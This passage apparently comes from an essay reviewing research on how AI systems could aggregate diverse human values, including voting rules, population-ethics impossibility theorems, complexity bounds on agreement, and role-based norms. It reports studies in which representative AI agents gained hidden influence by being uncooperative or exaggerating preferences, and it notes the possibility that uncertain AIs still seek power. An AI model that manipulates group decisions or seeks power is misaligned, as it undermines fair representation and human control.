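Few people have the time to vote on every policy an AI company makes. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a substitute in which an AI agent interviews each person, then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. After each round, another AI drafts a policy, and its last draft becomes the group's decision, with no formal voting rule.

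The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people were asked to write a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched the task to dividing a budget between four priorities, where more money for one means less for another, and the agents disagreed. Broad wording can hide a conflict that becomes unavoidable when a system makes actual decisions.

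In 5,947 budget discussions, again with invented people, the researchers varied the agents' instructions. An agent moved the final budget closer to its owner's wishes when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences as numbers. Telling it to exaggerate those numbers also helped, but less than telling it to state them plainly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, as did agents running on Claude Opus 5. Arguing logically rather than through personal stories made no significant difference.

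These effects amount to hidden weights. Someone who knows how to instruct an agent, or whose agent runs on a better model, gets extra influence that no one has approved. In the food project, by contrast, participants could see that staff had 46% of the votes and could object. If everyone learned how to instruct their agents, the advantage would presumably shrink, and the discussions would become longer and less cooperative. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but haven't tested this.

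They then recruited Americans through an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and analysed answers from 746 of them. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to the discussion, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

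Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. Based on the reported effect sizes, agents closed less of the gap on the other measures of satisfaction, about 58% when people compared the three processes directly and 40% in ratings given during each process.

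Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to taking part themselves. One participant, whose agent was too accommodating, felt the agent had been "steamrolled". People therefore have reason to want a pushy agent, which gets them better results and is more satisfying to have. But 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

### Did people accept the results?

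Most of the evidence about acceptance concerns the process. Participants in the food project said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer, and some became more sympathetic to the charity after seeing how hard its decisions were. But they were volunteers who had spent up to a year working with the researchers, and one said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. In the study of agents, people who already used AI a lot or had positive attitudes towards it were more satisfied with all three processes.

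There is much less evidence about people whose preferences are outvoted. One volunteer in the food project learned that staff gave little weight to the things she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it, but she trusted the charity less. The 746 people in the study of agents negotiated with AI agents playing invented people, and never had to live with a budget they had opposed.

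None of these studies let people try several voting rules and then choose between them. Participants in the food project liked the Borda count, and some called it democratic, but three found it hard to think of an alternative. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that they would have chosen it over a lottery or a rule that protects the worst-off group.

Participants also had limited control over what they voted on. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. OpenAI's participants could rank four answers and criticise them in writing, but couldn't choose the topics. Anthropic's participants could propose their own statements, but the researchers decided which ones to remove. Both companies were also free to ignore the results, so neither exercise tested whether a developer would carry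 out a public decision it thought was wrong.

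## Which other arguments conclude that no single objective can serve everyone?

Some researchers think that no single objective can serve everyone, however people vote. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argued from population ethics that no satisfactory objective exists. Results about how much communication and computation the task would need don't settle whether one exists, but suggest that nobody could find it in practice. Other critics, such as Gabriel, accept that developers could build one and ask what would entitle them to impose it on people who disagree.

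### A cycle without voters

Some decisions affect who will exist and how well they will live. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, and so trades off people's length of life, quality of life and fertility. To rank every possible result, it needs a view on whether more people or happier people would be better. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking fits several common intuitions about this. Eckersley presents a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which has four conditions:

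- *Quality*: there is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any well-off group, any lower level of welfare and any level in between. If enough people live at the lower level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to live at the level in between.
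- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

The following invented numbers show the conflict. Lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

| Population | Members | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 | 100 |
| X | The same 1,000, plus 999,000 others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
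| Y | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000,000 | 3 |

Suppose W is a population of the kind the quality condition describes, and 999,000 people are enough for inequality aversion to apply. X is at least as good as W, because the original 1,000 are better off and the others have positive welfare. Y is at least as good as X by inequality aversion. (Average welfare also rises, from 1.1 to 2.) Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off. So Z is better than W, but the quality condition requires W to be at least as good as Z.

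A single person could hold all four intuitions, so this cycle can arise even when people don't disagree. Eckersley points out that learning from human feedback doesn't remove it, because a supervisor who judges the four pairs one at a time may give those same conflicting answers.

Familiar objectives avoid the cycle by violating one of the conditions. Maximising total welfare ranks Z above W (3 million to 100,000), which violates the quality condition. Philosophers call this ranking the *repugnant conclusion*. Maximising average welfare ranks W above X (100 to 1.1), which violates dominance addition.

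An AI can therefore have a complete ranking of outcomes, but whoever supplies it must reject at least one of the four intuitions. Some philosophers do so by accepting the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such ranking into an AI while people disagree so much about which intuition to reject. His argument is strongest for systems that make decisions about health care or war, and weaker for chatbots, whose replies rarely affect who will exist. Eckersley warns, though, that many small decisions can add up to a large one.

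### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley proposes an objective that leaves some comparisons unsettled. One version is a *partial ordering*, which may rank two outcomes, treat them as equal or leave them unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle must stay unsettled. If the AI left only W and Z unranked, its other three comparisons would still imply that Z is better than W. It could instead rank X, Y and Z against one another but leave W unranked against all three.

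The other version gives each comparison a probability. Suppose the AI thinks that some complete ranking is correct but doesn't know which. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle with n steps, that minimum is 1/n.

The AI still has to act when two outcomes are unranked. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing. He admits that none of these is ideal. An AI that treated unranked outcomes as interchangeable could move from Z to W and then from W to X, even though it ranks X below Z. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of the options it had given up.

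When an AI can assign probabilities to which action is best, Eckersley suggests that it take the most probable one if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose an AI is unsure which moral theory is correct, and the probabilities it gives to different rankings match the shares of the 23 voters who hold them. B then has a 39% chance of being best and A has 35%. The AI would choose B if the required margin were 3 percentage points and ask for supervision if it were 5. This is plurality voting with moral theories as the voters. The Borda count would choose C from the same probabilities, so the AI's designers would still have to pick a voting rule.

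Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AIs with uncertain objectives would be less likely to take power away from people, but he doesn't prove it. Power helps with most goals, so an AI that was unsure which goal was right might still seek power.

### How much would agreement cost?

Even if a satisfactory objective exists, people might never agree on it. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) argues that encoding "all human values" is intractable, even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

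In Nayebi's model, N agents, some of them people and some AIs, assess M objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and beliefs, and they exchange messages until any two of them have estimates of each objective's expected value that differ by at most ε. They must achieve this with a probability above 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least proportional to

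M · N² · log(1/ε)

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves this with an example in which agents must share private numbers.

This bound alone does not rule out agreement. With 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 660 million bits if we ignore the constant factor. That is about 83 kilobytes per agent, or roughly 14,000 words of text. But if every situation needs its own objective, agreement requires an impractical amount of communication, because 100 yes-or-no features can describe about 10³⁰ situations. For one class of protocols, in which each message changes beliefs only moderately, the bound also grows in proportion to the number of situations. Agreement could then require too much communication even with few objectives.

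Nayebi also proves that the agents can always reach agreement, with a number of messages at most proportional to

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)

where D is the number of situations. If δ is also 0.01, the second term comes to 10³⁵ messages in the example with 1,000 agents. Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but here those terms separate a long discussion from an impossible one.

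Agents with limited computing power may need far longer. In Nayebi's example, two agents with one objective might need a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. But this is an upper limit for one method, which makes the agents hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners, and another method might be much faster.

The model also leaves out the conflict that voting rules and weights are meant to settle. Two people may agree on exactly how much religious users and secular users value each reply to a mourner. They then fully agree in Nayebi's sense, but they may still want the AI to give different replies.

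Nayebi advises looking for a small set of values that nearly everyone accepts, and concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. One candidate value is *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. This advice is compatible with giving an AI a single, modest objective.

### A trilemma for RLHF

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no version of RLHF can represent a diverse population, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and remain affordable. They say that achieving the first two requires a number of operations at least proportional to

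κ · 2^d / (ε² · n · δ)

Here d is the number of features that describe the context, n is the size of the population, ε is the permitted error in representing people's values, δ is the permitted chance that the AI performs unacceptably when conditions change, and κ is another factor. The paper states this bound without proof.

A larger population lowers the bound, because n is in the denominator, so the formula does not support the claim that large populations cause the problem. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that meeting the guarantees would take between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵¹ operations. The formula gives the lower figure for 50 features and a million people, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1. A single modern AI chip can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds. The higher figure is far beyond any computer, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the number of features. The term 2^d also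 appears to treat every combination of features as a separate case, whereas a reward model learns about new cases from similar ones.

Sahoo and colleagues' definition of representativeness requires only that developers estimate a policy's average value to the population with an error of at most ε. A policy that ignored a minority completely would pass if developers knew its average value accurately. Estimating an average also takes fairly few people. If each person can report a value between 0 and 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nearly that many, 15,000. Choosing the best of many policies takes more data, but Sahoo and colleagues don't show why it should take the 10 million to 100 million samples they call for.

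They recommend that developers decide openly what to give up. For example, developers could protect a core of about 30 values based on human rights, or defend only against plausible attacks. They acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty, and worry that companies will use the trilemma to excuse biased systems.

### Decisions that come before any vote

Some proposals for AI ethics are meant to spare designers from choosing values themselves. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Baum (2020) replies in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that somebody must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

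Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. It may drive faster and use more energy than people affected by its pollution would like. Giving those people standing would slow the car down, and giving future generations standing might slow it further. Elections usually exclude children, but about a quarter of humanity is under 15.

Measurement is difficult because people are inconsistent. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people care about the future, which reported annual discount rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm 50 years away counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all. The weight an AI gives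 to the future could therefore depend on which study its designers used.

Apart from the choice of voting rule, aggregation is difficult because some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. One person may think that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever be told how to drive. An AI can't add up these preferences if it treats both as infinitely strong, and it misrepresents what both people believe if it caps their strength.

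Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI or to a vote, because they would first have to specify how the AI should decide or who should vote. Baum notes that women in the United States and other countries got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

This argument refutes the idea that designers can stay neutral by deferring to society. It leaves open whether deferring is better than imposing their own values, and Baum accepts that it may reduce how much they impose. Designers who instead choose a moral theory face similar questions. A utilitarian, for example, must decide whether to count animals and people who don't yet exist.

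The history of women's suffrage also suggests a reply to Baum, because a badly chosen electorate corrected itself. Designers can also repeat a vote with different choices of standing, measurement and aggregation. If the same answer wins with and without children's votes, they can use it without settling whether children should vote. Anthropic's public constitution, for instance, drew only on American adults, and the company could have checked whether including people from other countries would have changed it.

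### Principles that people could accept as fair

Gabriel argues that developers would not be entitled to build a moral theory into everyone's AI even if the theory were true. He starts from John Rawls's premise that reasonable people will continue to disagree about morality, whatever evidence and arguments they hear. A developer who found the true theory would therefore be unable to convince everyone and would have to impose it on some people. Gabriel considers three ways to find principles that people could accept despite this disagreement.

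The first is to build on what people already agree about. Human rights are the most promising case, because people from many religious and political traditions support them for their own reasons. But the rights with the widest support are mostly rights not to be harmed, which often don't determine what an AI should do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of guidelines for AI ethics, which found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but with very different interpretations of them. Companies had written more of the guidelines than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

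Another way is to ask what people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and subject to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. Harsanyi's similar thought experiment led him to average utility instead. The veil makes people impartial, but it doesn't determine how they should weigh gains against losses.

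Finally, people could discuss and vote on general principles and leave the AI to apply them. Gabriel concedes that this may bring back the paradoxes of voting. The advantage is that people can debate a few principles at length, which they could never do for every possible reply.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop this approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that telling an AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several people's interests are at stake and fails to justify the AI's behaviour to everyone it affects. They propose using fair processes to choose the principles, which may differ between contexts. People would still have to agree on which processes are fair. That may be easier, because people who expect to win some votes and lose others have a reason to want a process that treats both sides well. Permanent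 minorities have less reason to accept such a process unless it also protects them.

A society that can't rank every outcome may still agree that some are unacceptable, and its laws and rights record part of that agreement. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI does what its operator wants, from *social alignment*, which takes account of everyone the AI affects. They want governments to enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and to create new norms for AI systems themselves. Such norms might rule out a reply that mocks a mourner's religion, but they would leave open the choice between the religious, secular and neutral replies.

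### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that an aligned AI should satisfy people's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons. Preferences can change with time and context, and they may be incomplete, because someone may have no way to weigh two things they value against each other. Adding up such preferences need not produce an objective that improves people's lives or that they would accept.

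Annotators' choices between answers may not express their own preferences. An annotator who isn't religious can judge that a prayer is the better reply to someone who asked for one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) endorses the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that these choices are judgments about whether an answer meets some standard in a particular context. If so, fitted rewards are weak evidence of the annotators' welfare, and developers shouldn't treat an average reward as a measure of how well people fare. The 2026 paper adds that training data capture people's judgments at one moment, while people and their norms keep changing.

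Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. A tutor, for example, might have a duty to explain a problem even when the pupil would prefer just the answer. Society would then have many AI systems with different standards, and none would have to represent humanity's combined preferences.

This proposal makes agreement easier, because people with opposing views on religion may still agree that an assistant should not offer a prayer unless the user wants one. But they may disagree about what a good assistant does, and those judgments can form a majority cycle just as preferences can. Negotiators may also agree only because vague wording hides a conflict, a risk that the experiments by Anthis and colleagues illustrated. They need a rule for what happens if talks fail, and that rule will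 favour whoever is happiest without a deal.

The proposal works best for narrow roles, such as a coding assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant has to deal with religion, politics and medicine, so the people negotiating its norms would disagree about most of the things society disagrees about.

### A separate world for each person

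In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a simulated world designed around their own values, so that no one would have to compromise. He assumes that a future AI could learn what each person values.

People would still share the computers that run these worlds, so they would need a rule for dividing computing power and someone to keep the system secure. They would also need to decide whether the inhabitants of a simulated world can suffer and, if so, what its owner may do to them. Some people want to be with their real friends and family, who may prefer worlds of their own. Others care about what happens in strangers' worlds, as Prude cared about what Lewd read. Separate worlds would reduce the number of conflicts, but people would still need common rules for the rest, including some of the most serious.

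### Acting without a perfect rule

Sen proved some of the best-known impossibility theorems but did not think they made collective decisions hopeless. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), he argued that many of these theorems result from using too little information, especially about how one person's gains compare with another's. Rough comparisons are often enough. For example, we can be confident, without measuring anyone's utility exactly, that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained.

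Rough comparisons can also rule out options on the Pareto front. All six replies in the earlier table are on the front. If we switch from reply 4 to reply 6, group 1 loses seven units and group 2 gains three. Even if we know only that a unit is worth at most twice as much to group 2 as to group 1, we can conclude that the switch lowers total welfare.

Sen also explained why impossibility theorems are so common. Theorists who want to single out one voting rule keep adding conditions until only one rule remains, and one more condition may then leave none. An impossibility theorem may therefore mean that the conditions were slightly too demanding, and that relaxing one of them would allow several reasonable rules.

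Gabriel cites Sen's view that a perfect system for combining people's interests or values is unlikely, and describes designing such systems as an art. Parliaments, courts and hospitals already make decisions that most people accept, although none of them has found a way around Arrow's theorem or solved population ethics. Their example is a good reason to doubt that an impossibility theorem rules out an acceptable objective for an AI.

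However, people tolerate imperfect institutions partly because they can appeal against a decision, vote a government out or go to a different hospital. A bad rule for allocating kidneys harms one hospital's patients until someone changes it, but a mistake in the objective of a widely used AI can affect millions of people at once, and they may have no way to appeal. Sen's reply therefore supports using an imperfect objective only if the people it affects can challenge it and get it changed.
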